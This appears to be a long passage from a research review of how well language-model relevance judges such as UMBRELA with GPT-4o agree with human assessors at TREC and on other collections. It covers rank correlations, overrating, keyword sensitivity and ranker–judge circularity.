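GPT-4o graded the pools for all 301 topics with UMBRELA's prompt. NIST's assessors graded the complete pools for 27 topics, an average of 332 passages per topic, or about 9,000 in total. The assessors picked topics that interested them, so the 27 are not a random sample. Upadhyay and colleagues scored every run on the 27 topics twice, once with each set of grades, and compared the two rankings of the runs. The table gives tau for the runs' average scores and the mean of the taus calculated for each topic separately.

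| Measure | Tau, average scores | Mean tau, single topics |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG at 20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| NDCG at 100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall at 100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

The 77 runs form 2,926 pairs, and a tau of 0.890 means that the two sets of grades put about 160 of those pairs, or 5.5 percent, in opposite orders. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's grades can replace the assessors' grades for measuring how well runs perform overall.

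The higher figures at a depth of 100 may partly reflect how the organisers built the pools. Only the top 20 passages of each run were certain to enter a pool, so many passages further down have no grade from either judge. Both calculations treat these ungraded passages as not relevant, which makes the two sets of scores more alike. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest another reason, that measures become more stable when they use more of each list.

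### How averaging over topics hides errors

On single topics, the mean tau for NDCG at 20 was 0.553, so the assessors and UMBRELA disagreed on the order of about 22 percent of system pairs. Averaging over topics can hide these disagreements completely. In the example below, the human grades give three systems the same scores on every query, while the model judge makes different errors on each.

| System | Human score, every query | Judge, query 1 | Judge, query 2 | Judge, query 3 | Judge's mean |
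|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Tau with human order | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The judge reverses A and B on the first query and B and C on the second. Its mean tau on single queries is only 0.56, but its average scores match the human ones exactly because each system's errors cancel out across queries. If errors on different topics are independent, the error in a system's average shrinks with the square root of the number of topics, so with 27 topics it is about a fifth of the error on one topic.

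The results from smaller samples of topics fit this explanation. When Upadhyay and colleagues repeatedly drew 18 of the 27 topics at random, tau for NDCG at 20 averaged 0.811, and with nine topics it averaged 0.768. They consider about ten topics enough for a reasonable correlation, but a tau of 0.768 means roughly one pair of systems in nine is in the wrong order.

UMBRELA accounts for only part of the low agreement on single topics. Many of the 77 runs have nearly equal scores on any one topic, so a small difference in grading can reorder them. A second human assessor would also have reordered some runs, but the organisers lacked the time and money to have two people grade the same topics.

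Errors on single queries matter to a search team that wants to know where its system fails. Thomas and colleagues ranked the 250 queries of TREC-Robust from hardest to easiest, first with the assessors' labels and then with GPT-4's. Tau between the two rankings was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the measure, compared with 0.77 to 0.86 for the order of 110 runs. A team can therefore trust a model judge more to compare two systems than to find the queries on which its own system does worst, and a person should read the results for those queries before anyone tries to fix them.

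### When people filter or edit the model's grades

NIST also tried two ways of dividing the grading between assessors and UMBRELA. For 29 topics, UMBRELA removed the passages it had graded 0, and assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades. For another 30 topics, assessors received the remaining passages sorted by UMBRELA's grade and could change any grade they disagreed with. Both methods cut the number of passages assessors had to read by about 40 percent. The table compares the order of search systems by NDCG at 20 under UMBRELA's grades with their order under each set of human grades.

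| Work done by people | Topics | Tau, average scores | Mean tau, single topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading every passage | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Grading what UMBRELA had not removed | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Editing UMBRELA's grades | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

Agreement on single topics rises down the table, but this does not indicate better grading. The filtered and edited labels both include all of UMBRELA's zeros, and the editors also started from its other grades, so both sets were bound to resemble UMBRELA's labels.

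Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether human help made the labels more accurate. They ranked runs using the filtered and edited grades, then compared that order with the order from fully human grades. Agreement was no better than with UMBRELA alone, and they concluded that the extra human work had no obvious benefit.

However, the comparison put the two shared methods at a disadvantage. UMBRELA graded the same 27 topics as the assessors, while the filtered and edited grades came from other topics. Systems do better on some topics than on others, so changing the topics lowers tau even if the grading is perfect. Filtering and editing still did about as well as UMBRELA, so they may have produced better labels. To find out, NIST would need different assessors to grade the same topics by each method.

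Filtering also prevents assessors from correcting a wrong 0, because they never see the passage. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", an assessor gave a 3 to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, and UMBRELA gave it a 0. Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with UMBRELA. A filter would have prevented the assessor's mistake here, but it would hide a relevant passage if the model were wrong. Assessors who could see UMBRELA's grades did correct some of them, for example by raising 75 passages from a 1 to a 3.

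*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment from the same track, comparing people with GPT-4o on whether a cited passage supports a sentence fully, partly or not at all. People who worked alone gave the same label as GPT-4o for 56 percent of 6,742 sentences, while those who first saw GPT-4o's label agreed with it on 72 percent of 4,165 sentences from other topics. But tau for the order of the 45 submitted systems was lower in the second group, at 0.79 to 0.82, than in the first, at 0.88 to 0.89. The second group had 14 topics and the first had 22, which may explain the drop. As with relevance grades, seeing the model's labels increased agreement on individual labels but not on the order of systems.

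### Agreement among the best systems

A high tau can come mostly from easy comparisons. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, pointed out that some of the TREC 2024 systems were so weak that any judge would rank them at the bottom. They removed the weaker systems, as ranked by the human grades, and recalculated tau for NDCG at 20.

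| Systems included | Tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 5.5% |
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 8% |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

Researchers who propose a new method usually have to show that it beats the best existing ones, so the last two rows matter most to them. The system that UMBRELA ranked first came fifth under the human grades, and the system that the human grades ranked first came sixth under UMBRELA's. A run that one team had deliberately built around model grades came fifth under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the human ones. That run doesn't explain the low figures in the table, because the human grades placed it outside the top 20.

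Even if the judge were equally accurate for all systems, tau would be lower among the best ones, because their scores tend to be close. Suppose the judge's average score for each system differs from the human score by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The judge will then reverse the human ordering of almost no pairs of systems whose scores are 0.10 apart, 4 percent of pairs that are 0.05 apart and 36 percent of pairs that are 0.01 apart. A second human assessor would also reverse many of the pairs with close scores.

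Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that only 27 topics had full human grades and that the results have no error bars, so some of the reversals could be due to chance. A tau of 0.51 among 20 systems means that UMBRELA and the human assessors disagree on the order of about 46 of the 190 pairs. If the human grades show no significant difference between two systems, UMBRELA makes no clear mistake by reversing them, and nobody has reported how many of the 46 pairs differ significantly. Their objection still undermines the claim that UMBRELA can replace assessors in a close contest, because those who make that claim need to show that it can pick the winner.

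More topics should reduce the random part of the error. In the TREC-Robust test, which had 250 topics, Thomas and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels and the assessors' labels put the same three runs at the top on each of three measures. Those three may have been variants of one system, so the researchers also compared the best run from each of the 14 groups. By precision at 10, both sets of labels gave the same top five groups. This agreement is encouraging, but the systems date from 2004 and none of them used a language model like GPT-4.

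### Similar orders from very different labels

The TREC 2024 study tested one judge, so it can't show how much the choice of judge matters. The LLMJudge collection has 42 sets of labels for the same 4,423 passages. The organisers produced nine of the sets, and participating teams produced the rest. According to *Judging the Judges*, kappa with the human assessors ranged from 0.06 to 0.29 on the four-grade scale, while tau for the order of systems ranged only from 0.83 to 0.95. The table shows six of the sets. The human assessors gave 377 passages a grade of 3.

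| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Passages graded 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt | 0.29 | 0.90 | 249 |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 0.26 | 0.88 | 387 |
| Llama-3-8B with the Bing prompt | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B trained on earlier TREC grades | 0.18 | 0.95 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt | 0.08 | 0.92 | 200 |
| FLAN-T5-large, checking ten key facts | 0.06 | 0.87 | 359 |

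GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt had the highest kappa of all 42 entries, but 24 others had a higher tau. The two Llama judges ordered the systems very well even though one never gave a 3 and the other gave only 17. The FLAN-T5 judge gave nearly the right number of 3s but mostly to the wrong passages, and it had the lowest kappa.

A team that wants labels to train a search engine should therefore not choose a judge by its tau. Tau is also too coarse to separate the good judges here. By the earlier estimate, the best entry reversed 11 of 464 pairs of systems and the worst reversed 40. The test has only 25 queries, so a different set could easily change the order of entries that are a few pairs apart.

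### Bing's comparison with searchers' own labels

All of these tests count the assessor's label as correct. This was reasonable for TREC-Robust, because the assessors had written the topics and knew what they wanted. A commercial search engine usually relies on assessors who have to guess what someone else meant by a query, so when a model's label differs from theirs, the model's label may be closer to what the searcher wanted.

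Thomas and colleagues tested different kinds of labeller at Bing against labels from the searchers themselves. Employees and contractors marked results as good, neutral or bad during their normal searches, and members of the public sent in feedback. Each query had a description of what the searcher needed. From these labels, the researchers made about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, in about ten languages, and counted how often each kind of labeller preferred the better one.

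| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost | Relative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, with training and close supervision | +19% | 5 | 1/15 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 | 1/100 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 |

GPT-4 was more accurate than every group of people, including the scientists and engineers who worked on Bing's metrics, and it was 160 times cheaper than those employees. It was 28 percent more accurate than typical crowd workers, and the employees were 24 percent more accurate, so GPT-4's lead over the employees was only about 3 percent. Typical crowd workers must have chosen correctly in at most 78 percent of pairs, because otherwise a 28 percent improvement would put GPT-4 above 100 percent.

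Microsoft was reporting on its own system, with private data, and published neither the accuracies nor any margin of error. The team had tested many prompts for GPT-4 against searchers' labels and chosen the best. If the comparison included the same labels, it favoured GPT-4. The descriptions of what searchers needed also helped GPT-4, and Thomas and colleagues expect lower accuracy on ordinary queries without them.

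Two later observations support the result, although they also come from Microsoft. Trained assessors regrade a sample of the model's labels every week, and when disagreement shifts sharply, investigators side with the model as often as with the assessors. Retraining part of Bing's ranking system on the model's labels also improved relevance by about as much as six months of ordinary work. This evidence gives a company that now depends on crowd workers a strong reason to test a model judge. It is weaker evidence about TREC, where the assessors are better trained and often wrote the topics.

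### Evidence from Portuguese collections

Bing's results combine several languages, and most public tests are in English. The Brazilian audit court data is an exception, and four experts and three models graded the same documents in it. The models' order of systems generally matched the human order better when systems were ranked by NDCG than by precision or recall. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. On this measure, the tau between the model and human orders was 0.94 for GPT-5-mini and Sabiazinho-4 and 0.83 to 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Mistakes in grading documents below the first relevant one can change precision or recall but not mean reciprocal rank.

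DeepSeek's grades were the closest to the human average, but it ranked the systems no better than the others did. The same pattern appeared in LLMJudge.

The models also disagreed with the experts about many documents on which the experts agreed with each other. In 437 of 812 cases, every expert who graded a document gave it the same grade. DeepSeek matched this shared grade for about 75 percent of these documents, GPT-5-mini for 57 to 58 percent and Sabiazinho-4 for 53 to 65 percent, depending on the prompt. Most of the mismatches were on documents that every expert had called irrelevant.

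A second study, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026), extended the work to other Portuguese collections. It tested Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. Unlike a conventional language model, Jev can read text but can't write it. It chooses from a fixed set of answers and reports a probability for each. The table gives Jev's agreement with the existing labels of four collections.

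| Collection | Source of the existing labels | Weighted kappa | Tau, NDCG at 10 | Tau, mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormasTCU (audit court rules) | Four experts | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Ulysses-RFCorpus (bills in parliament) | One expert per document | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Quati (web pages) | A language model | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| JurisTCU (court decisions) | A language model, with review by an expert | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |

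The two highest kappas come from collections labeled by a language model, so they show agreement between models more than agreement with people. The results for the order of systems are more useful because both collections used for them have human labels, and the collection of bills has 692 queries. Fernandes and Pereira didn't test precision or recall, so it is unclear whether the weaker results for those measures would appear outside the small audit court collection.

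### Comparison with agreement between people

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well human assessors agree with each other. Fernandes and colleagues follow Voorhees in treating two rankings of systems as equivalent when tau is at least 0.9, because rankings based on different human assessors' judgments usually agree about that well. The next table shows the main figures beside the closest available measures of agreement between people.

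| Data | Statistic | Model and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-Robust, 2 grades | Kappa | 0.20 to 0.64, depending on the prompt | 0.24 to 0.58 |
| Deep Learning track, 4 grades | Kappa | 0.06 to 0.29 (2023 queries) | 0.11 to 0.27 (2019 queries) |
| NormasTCU, 3 grades | Weighted kappa | 0.32 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| TREC-Robust, order of runs | Tau | 0.77 to 0.86 | 0.94 (another collection, 33 runs) |
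| Deep Learning track, order of systems | Tau | 0.83 to 0.95 (2023 queries) | 0.88 to 0.90 (2019 queries) |
| NormasTCU, order by NDCG at 10 | Tau | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.94 |

In the Deep Learning rows, the best model judges seem to agree with assessors about as well as other people do. But the queries differ, and the top figure in each row is the best of 42 entries, while the human figures come from people who weren't selected for how well they agreed.

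NormasTCU allows the most direct comparison. On individual grades, even the two experts who agreed least had a weighted kappa of 0.55, which is higher than that of any model-expert pair.

The models ordered the systems nearly as well as a careful expert. The two experts who graded almost every document produced orders with taus of 0.94 and 0.92 against the order from everyone's averaged grades. The other two experts both had a tau of 0.54, at least partly because they left more than a tenth of the documents ungraded. This comparison favours the experts, since each one's own grades are part of the average. If a team can afford only one expert, who won't have time to finish, a model judge may well give a more reliable order.

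When a model and a human assessor disagree, the assessor is not always right. For the citation task at TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 cases on which GPT-4o and the NIST assessor had disagreed. The new label matched GPT-4o's in about 51 percent of cases and the assessor's in 31 to 37 percent, depending on whether the assessor had seen GPT-4o's label. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. The study used only one extra person, and checking a citation is a narrower task than judging relevance. Still, it shows that agreement scores can count a model's correct label as an error when the assessor missed something.

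### TREC 2025 and newer models

TREC's 2025 results are more mixed than its 2024 results. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports that even the best entries in its automatic grading task had low agreement with the assessors. The track's scale counts answered sub-questions, so a judge that misses one can easily be a grade off. These results are for individual grades, and the LLMJudge entries show that judges can have low agreement with assessors on grades and still rank systems well.

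Another 2025 track asked for systems that help readers decide whether to trust a news story. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes an automatic judge that graded the systems' output against rubrics, with a few graded examples in its prompt. How closely its ranking of systems matched the human ranking varied by task, with a tau of 0.68 for 33 runs on one task and 0.87 for 26 runs on a related one. Because the judge graded written output rather than retrieved documents, these figures are only indirect evidence of how well such judges agree with humans on relevance.

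Newer general-purpose models have not clearly raised agreement on grades. In Zhang and Li's test of polite and rude prompts, no model reached a weighted kappa above 0.50 when given the neutral prompt, and a cheaper model did nearly as well as the best flagship. Disagreement among human assessors may be part of the reason, since even a perfect judge can't match labels that another assessor would have changed. None of these studies tested how well the strongest models of late 2026 rank submitted systems.

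### Whether judges are right for the right reason

Agreement on grades doesn't show that a judge found the relevant part of a document. Suppose a parent wants to know the dose of paracetamol for a toddler, and a page gives the doses of both paracetamol and ibuprofen. A judge that looks only at the ibuprofen dose will correctly call the page relevant. It will also wrongly call a page relevant if it covers only ibuprofen.

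In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) looked for this kind of error in two test collections from INEX, a series of evaluations on retrieving parts of documents. INEX's assessors had read Wikipedia articles and highlighted all the relevant text and nothing else. The collections have 120 queries with human judgments and 10,329 relevant articles.

The researchers first asked three small models whether whole articles were relevant. They used all the relevant articles and a sample of non-relevant ones, including some that search systems had ranked in the top 100. The ranges cover the 2009 and 2010 collections.

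| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Top-100 non-relevant articles rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 to 94% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61 to 72% | 78 to 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57 to 64% | 81 to 83% |

Llama did best on the relevant articles only because it accepted most articles of either kind. The two OpenAI models were much better at rejecting non-relevant articles but missed more than a quarter of the relevant ones.

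Next, the models had to copy out the relevant text from articles that assessors had judged relevant. The prompt contained six example articles with the correct text for each. Saha and colleagues compared each model's selection with the assessor's, character by character. Precision is the share of the model's selection that the assessor also highlighted, and recall is the share of the assessor's highlights that the model found.

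On the 2009 collection, GPT-4.1-mini had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.72 with short articles as examples. With longer examples, precision fell to 0.58 and recall rose to 0.81. With both kinds of example, the assessor had left out about 40 percent of the text that GPT-4.1-mini selected. Llama had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.71 with the longer examples, but it got that recall by selecting more than half of the article in 81 percent of cases.

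The models had the most trouble when the relevant text was a small part of a long article or spread over several places. With the longer examples, GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 0.62 for articles with one relevant passage and 0.50 for articles with several. This is a concern when grading whole web pages, where the answer may be a single sentence. The passages UMBRELA graded at TREC were usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, so it had less text to search.

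Saha and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the articles on which Llama and GPT-4.1-mini had both failed. On the 2009 articles, precision rose from at most 0.08 to between 0.19 and 0.25. The researchers credit stronger reasoning, but at least part of the gain comes from how the articles were selected, because almost any third model would look better on articles chosen because the first two had failed on them.

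The study's conclusion that language models cannot replace human assessors is broader than its evidence supports. It tested three small models and had no second set of human highlights to show how much two people would differ over where a relevant passage begins and ends. The models also selected text and gave verdicts in response to separate prompts, so the verdicts may not have been based on the selected text. An experimenter can make a similar check on a current judge by asking for a supporting quotation with each grade and having a person read a sample of the quotations.

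## Why model judges grade too generously

Model judges usually give higher grades than human assessors, a tendency that researchers call overrating. Some of the excess arises because models draw inferences that assessors don't accept, interpret queries broadly, and may give a passage a higher grade for being long or repeating the query's words. The rest comes from ordinary mistakes. Many documents in a pool deserve a 0, the lowest grade, so a judge that misgrades one of them can only grade it too high.

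### The size of the excess at TREC 2024

On the 27 topics that assessors graded in full, UMBRELA and the assessors agreed on the top grade of 3 for 263 passages. Upadhyay and colleagues report that UMBRELA gave a 3 to another 384 passages that the assessors graded 2. Because 3 is the highest grade, assessors who disagreed with a 3 from UMBRELA could only grade the passage lower, so these two figures don't prove that UMBRELA was too generous. The assessors also gave a 3 to about 470 passages that UMBRELA graded lower.

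The totals for each grade are better evidence. The table shows the average number of passages per topic with each grade. The middle column shows the numbers calculated for a hypothetical unbiased judge that misgrades 40 percent of passages by one grade. Its errors go up or down at random, except that a 0 can only rise and a 3 can only fall. GPT-4o's match rates on older data imply about the same error rate for this mix of grades.

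| Grade | Assessors | Unbiased judge with random errors | UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 172 | 118 | 108 |
| 1 | 73 | 124 | 115 |
| 2 | 57 | 60 | 77 |
| 3 | 27 | 28 | 33 |
| Average grade | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.11 |

Random errors could explain most of the missing 0s and all of the extra 1s, but they don't explain the number of 2s and 3s. UMBRELA gave a 2 or 3 to 110 passages per topic, compared with 84 for the assessors and 88 for the unbiased judge. It therefore applied a lower standard than the assessors did for deciding that a passage answers the query.

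### Inferences and broad readings

Two of the disputed passages come from topics on which assessors graded only passages that UMBRELA had not rejected. For one of them, the query was "what change did marius make in the roman empire", and the passage listed clues about an unnamed Roman who rose from the lower class to command the army. UMBRELA correctly identified the man as Marius and gave the passage a 3, while the assessor gave it a 0. A searcher who didn't already know the story couldn't have made that inference. The clue that Upadhyay and colleagues quote also describes his career, not a change he made.

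The other query was about how people should dispose of their electronic devices. UMBRELA gave a 3 to a passage about recycling batteries and light bulbs, and the assessor gave it a 0. The right grade depends on whether batteries and light bulbs count as electronic devices, which is unclear from the query.

Assessors can be too generous as well. In the example about cancer rates on the east coast, Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with UMBRELA's lower grade. For a query about the social issues that goth rock addressed, an assessor saw a connection that UMBRELA missed in a passage that mentioned goth only briefly. Assessors gave the higher grade less often than UMBRELA did, but without a second assessor for each topic, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from these particular assessors being strict.

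### Other collections, and some strict judges

The excess was larger for some newer models on the Brazilian audit court data. GPT-5-mini gave 26 percent of the documents a grade of 0, compared with 63 percent in the experts' combined labels. Fernandes and colleagues found that the models' grades were too high by an average of 0.08 to 0.52 on the 0 to 2 scale. Asking for a justification first raised the average excess for two of the three models, with the largest increase for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 0.08 to 0.18.

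The experts unanimously called 360 documents irrelevant, but GPT-5-mini agreed on only about half of them, so ambiguous queries can't be the whole explanation. It agreed on about 85 percent of the 66 documents that the experts unanimously called relevant. The experts and the models may have disagreed partly because they read different text. The experts saw a title and summary and could open the full document. The models always worked from the full text, and a long regulation may mention the query's subject in passing.

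Some model judges are too strict. In the LLMJudge collection, the assessors' average grade was 0.90. Averages calculated from the grade counts in *Judging the Judges* range from 0.31 to 1.46 for the 42 sets of model labels, and 26 sets are above the assessors' average and 16 below it. All seven sets from GPT-4o are below. With UMBRELA's prompt, GPT-4o averaged 0.72, so it was too strict on these 2023 queries, though it was too generous on the 2024 ones. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini were also strict in the tests by Saha and colleagues. An experimenter therefore has to measure the direction of the error for each combination of model, prompt and collection.

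### The 2026 study of overrating

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* examines overrating in four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models graded passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning data using variations of UMBRELA's prompt. The table shows the 2019 results on the 0 to 3 scale. Confidence is the probability that the model assigned to its answer. The second-to-last column covers passages that both the model and the assessors accepted as relevant, and the last column covers those that the model accepted but the assessors rejected.

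| Judge | Graded too high | Graded too low | Average excess | Confidence, rightly accepted | Confidence, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 8% | 0.74 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50% | 12% | 0.56 | 0.902 | 0.881 |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 10% | 0.56 | 0.939 | 0.932 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.977 | 0.976 |

On the 2020 data, the average excess was between 0.52 and 0.90, a much larger error than UMBRELA made with GPT-4o at TREC 2024.

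Discarding low-confidence grades would remove little of the overrating, because the models' confidence was almost as high for wrong acceptances as for right ones. Gemma's was slightly higher for the wrong ones.

The study recommends judges like these for yes-or-no decisions, where they overrated a smaller share of passages. But the models overrated fewer passages when the researchers took the 0 to 3 grades and counted only 2s and 3s as relevant than when the prompt asked directly for a yes or no. A likely reason is that a yes-or-no prompt leaves the model to decide whether being on the right subject is enough to make a passage relevant, while the four-grade scale has a separate grade for such passages. Asking for a grade and applying the cutoff in a script looks like the better choice.

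The models also chose between two passages with different human grades. They consistently preferred the worse passage in at most about 10 percent of pairs. In up to 45 percent, they changed their choice when the passages swapped places. This happened in nearly a third of pairs even when one passage was the query's best and the other was non-relevant. The study counts these reversals as overrating because the model failed to tell a good passage from a poor one. But position bias explains the reversals at least as well, and a reversal doesn't show that the model would give the poor passage a high grade.

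### Passage length and shared words

To find out which features of a passage affect its grade, the same researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference. All four models graded summaries lower than the originals. Some of that drop may be deserved, because a summary can lose the detail that the query asks for, and only the model that wrote the summaries checked whether they kept the original meaning.

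Lengthening the passages raised the grades of those that had started low and sometimes lowered the grades of those that had started high. Random changes would produce the same pattern, because low grades have more room to rise and high grades have more room to fall. The evidence that short passages lose marks is therefore stronger than the evidence that long ones gain them.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found that many gave an irrelevant passage a higher grade if it contained words from the query. GPT-4o was among the least affected.

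The 2026 study separated the effect of words from the effect of meaning. It added one sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had graded 0. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using "goldfish" or "grow", another used both words but gave no answer, and a third was the query itself.

- The answer without the query's words usually raised the grade to 1 or 2, and rarely to 3.
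- The words without an answer raised Gemma's grades about as much as a real answer did, but Qwen's mostly stayed at 0.
- The query alone led Gemma to give most of the passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were much less affected.

The study describes the first result as a failure to recognise relevant content, which is too harsh. One useful sentence in an otherwise irrelevant passage fits the description of a 2, which is an answer hidden in other material. The second and third results are clear errors.

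Saha and colleagues found only a weak link between generous grading and the number of words an article shares with the query. For non-relevant articles, they compared Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of relevance with a standard keyword-matching score. The rank correlation was 0.26 for one collection and 0.28 for the other. This conflicts with the other experiments less than it seems to, because all of these articles had ranked among the top 100 search results. Most of them probably shared many words with the query, which leaves little variation in word overlap to correlate with the model's estimates.

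The weakness therefore persists in some small open models but is slight in others of similar size. None of the three studies tested a flagship model from 2026, so it is unknown how much of the weakness remains in the strongest judges.

### When generosity changes the result

A judge that raises every grade by the same amount keeps systems in the same order only while the scale has room for the higher grades. Suppose a judge raises every grade by one, up to the maximum of 3. The assessor gives system A's three results grades of 3, 3 and 2, system B's 3, 2 and 2, and system C's 1, 1 and 0. The judge gives A and B three 3s each, so they tie, while C still comes last. This problem affects the best systems most, because they have the most results near the top of the scale.

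A judge's sensitivity to shared words could even reverse the order of two systems, by raising one's score more than the other's. Suppose a keyword search engine returns ten passages, five of them relevant, and an engine that matches by meaning returns ten, six of them relevant. The keyword engine's five irrelevant passages all contain the query's words, and the judge accepts two of them as a result. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the keyword engine's measured precision is 0.7 and the other engine's is 0.6.

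The Brazilian data can't rule out this kind of error, even though the models' generous grading left the order of the systems by NDCG largely unchanged. Under the experts' labels, the top seven of the 15 systems were all variants of one keyword method, so a judge that favoured shared words would also have kept them at the top.

Generous grading always matters when a team uses the score itself, for example to decide whether a search engine is good enough to release. To correct the score, the team needs human labels for a sample of the documents.

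### Whether stricter descriptions help

A stricter grade description only helps if it tightens the boundary between relevant and irrelevant passages. Requiring "the exact answer" for a 3 can move passages from 3 to 2, but both grades usually count as relevant on this scale, so precision and recall stay the same. All of the prompts that Alaofi and colleagues tested had this requirement, yet the models differed widely in how leniently they graded. The assessors graded 33 percent of the passages 2 or 3. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o did so for 32 percent, GPT-4 for 53 percent, Claude 3 Opus for 61 percent and Command-R+ for 84 percent.

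Making a judge stricter also makes it miss more relevant passages. When a different prompt asked GPT-4 to explain its grade, it accepted 31 percent of the passages, close to the assessors' 33 percent. The assessors agreed with 68 percent of its acceptances, up from 56 percent with the shortest prompt. But the published figures imply that it found only about 64 percent of the relevant passages, down from about 90 percent. Its acceptance rate was close to the assessors' partly because wrong rejections offset wrong acceptances.

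One LLMJudge team tried to counter overrating by running GPT-4o with two prompts and keeping the lower grade. This had worked best on the practice data, where assessors had graded 62 percent of passages 0. On the test data, where only 45 percent were 0s, it did worse than UMBRELA's prompt alone, with a kappa of 0.27 instead of 0.29 and a tau of 0.87 instead of 0.90. GPT-4o was already too strict on the test queries, and keeping the lower grade could only make it stricter.

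Telling judges what the searcher needs is a more precise remedy than asking them to be strict in general. Keller and colleagues tested generated descriptions and narratives, which made judges stricter on both the 2019 and 2020 queries. The share of 2020 passages judged relevant fell from 63 to 51 percent. The assessors judged 32 percent relevant, so the change closed about 40 percent of the gap. The narrative alone produced nearly all of the reduction, probably because it contains the rules on what counts as relevant.

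Such rules can address the disputed TREC passages. A narrative could state whether batteries and light bulbs count as electronic devices. An instruction to judge only what the passage states would rule out filling in Marius's name. Nobody has tested these changes on the TREC topics, and none of the studies here changed the scale's wording while keeping the model, queries and assessors the same. A team that tightens its rubric should therefore test the new wording on a sample with the same share of irrelevant documents as the pool it plans to grade, and count the relevant documents the judge rejects under it.

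## Preference for rankings made by similar models

Many search engines now use language models to order their results, so a model judge often grades another model's work, and sometimes its own. The judge may be biased in three ways. It may favour rankings produced by language models over other rankings. It may favour the output of its own model or model family (self-preference). It may also favour documents written by a language model, whichever system retrieved them. Evidence for one of these biases doesn't establish the others, because a judge could favour model-based rankings without favouring model-written documents.

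Circularity, a related fault in experimental design, occurs when a model evaluates a ranking that it or a closely related model produced. It can distort the scores even if the judge has no preference for rankings made by similar models.

### Grading and ranking as the same task

Most rankers based on language models are re-rankers. A fast method such as BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, first retrieves 100 or 1,000 documents. The re-ranker then scores how well each document answers the query and sorts the documents by score. A model judge also reads a query and a document and returns a number. Clarke and Dietz quote Soboroff's statement that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem" to support their argument.

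If an engineer sorts a system's results by the judge's grades, the judge will give that list a nearly perfect NDCG. Only good documents that the system failed to retrieve can lower the score. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) compares this with declaring BM25's top ten documents relevant for every query. BM25 would then have perfect precision at 10, but nobody would accept that result.

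The ranker and the judge don't have to be the same model for this to happen, as long as they make the same mistakes. Take the earlier judge that accepts 90 percent of relevant documents and 30 percent of the rest. It gives an unrelated system with a true precision of 0.60 a measured precision of 0.66. Suppose another system also has a true precision of 0.60 but learned to rank from the judge's labels, so the judge accepts 70 percent of its non-relevant results. Its measured precision is

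$$0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.7 \times 0.40 = 0.82$$

An unrelated system with a true precision of 0.80 would score only 0.78, so the worse system scores higher. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognise the system.

A judge can't measure the quality of a ranker that copies it, but it may still be useful for rankers that work differently. A judge can also be much larger and slower than a search engine's ranker, which has to respond while the searcher waits. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how many mistakes real judges and rankers share.

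### Rankings built from human labels

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) describe their experiment in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* as the first to show that judges favour rankers based on language models. They had four Gemini models grade passages for the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning queries with UMBRELA's prompt. They excluded the smallest model because its labels agreed with human labels no more than expected by chance.

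Every ranking in the experiment reordered the same 100 passages that BM25 retrieved for each query. Seven rankings came from re-rankers based on language models. Six more, called oracle rankings, came from the TREC assessors' labels. One of these sorted the passages by label. The other five started from that order and swapped one or two of the top passages with passages from the bottom of the list. The table shows NDCG at 10 for some of the 2019 rankings.

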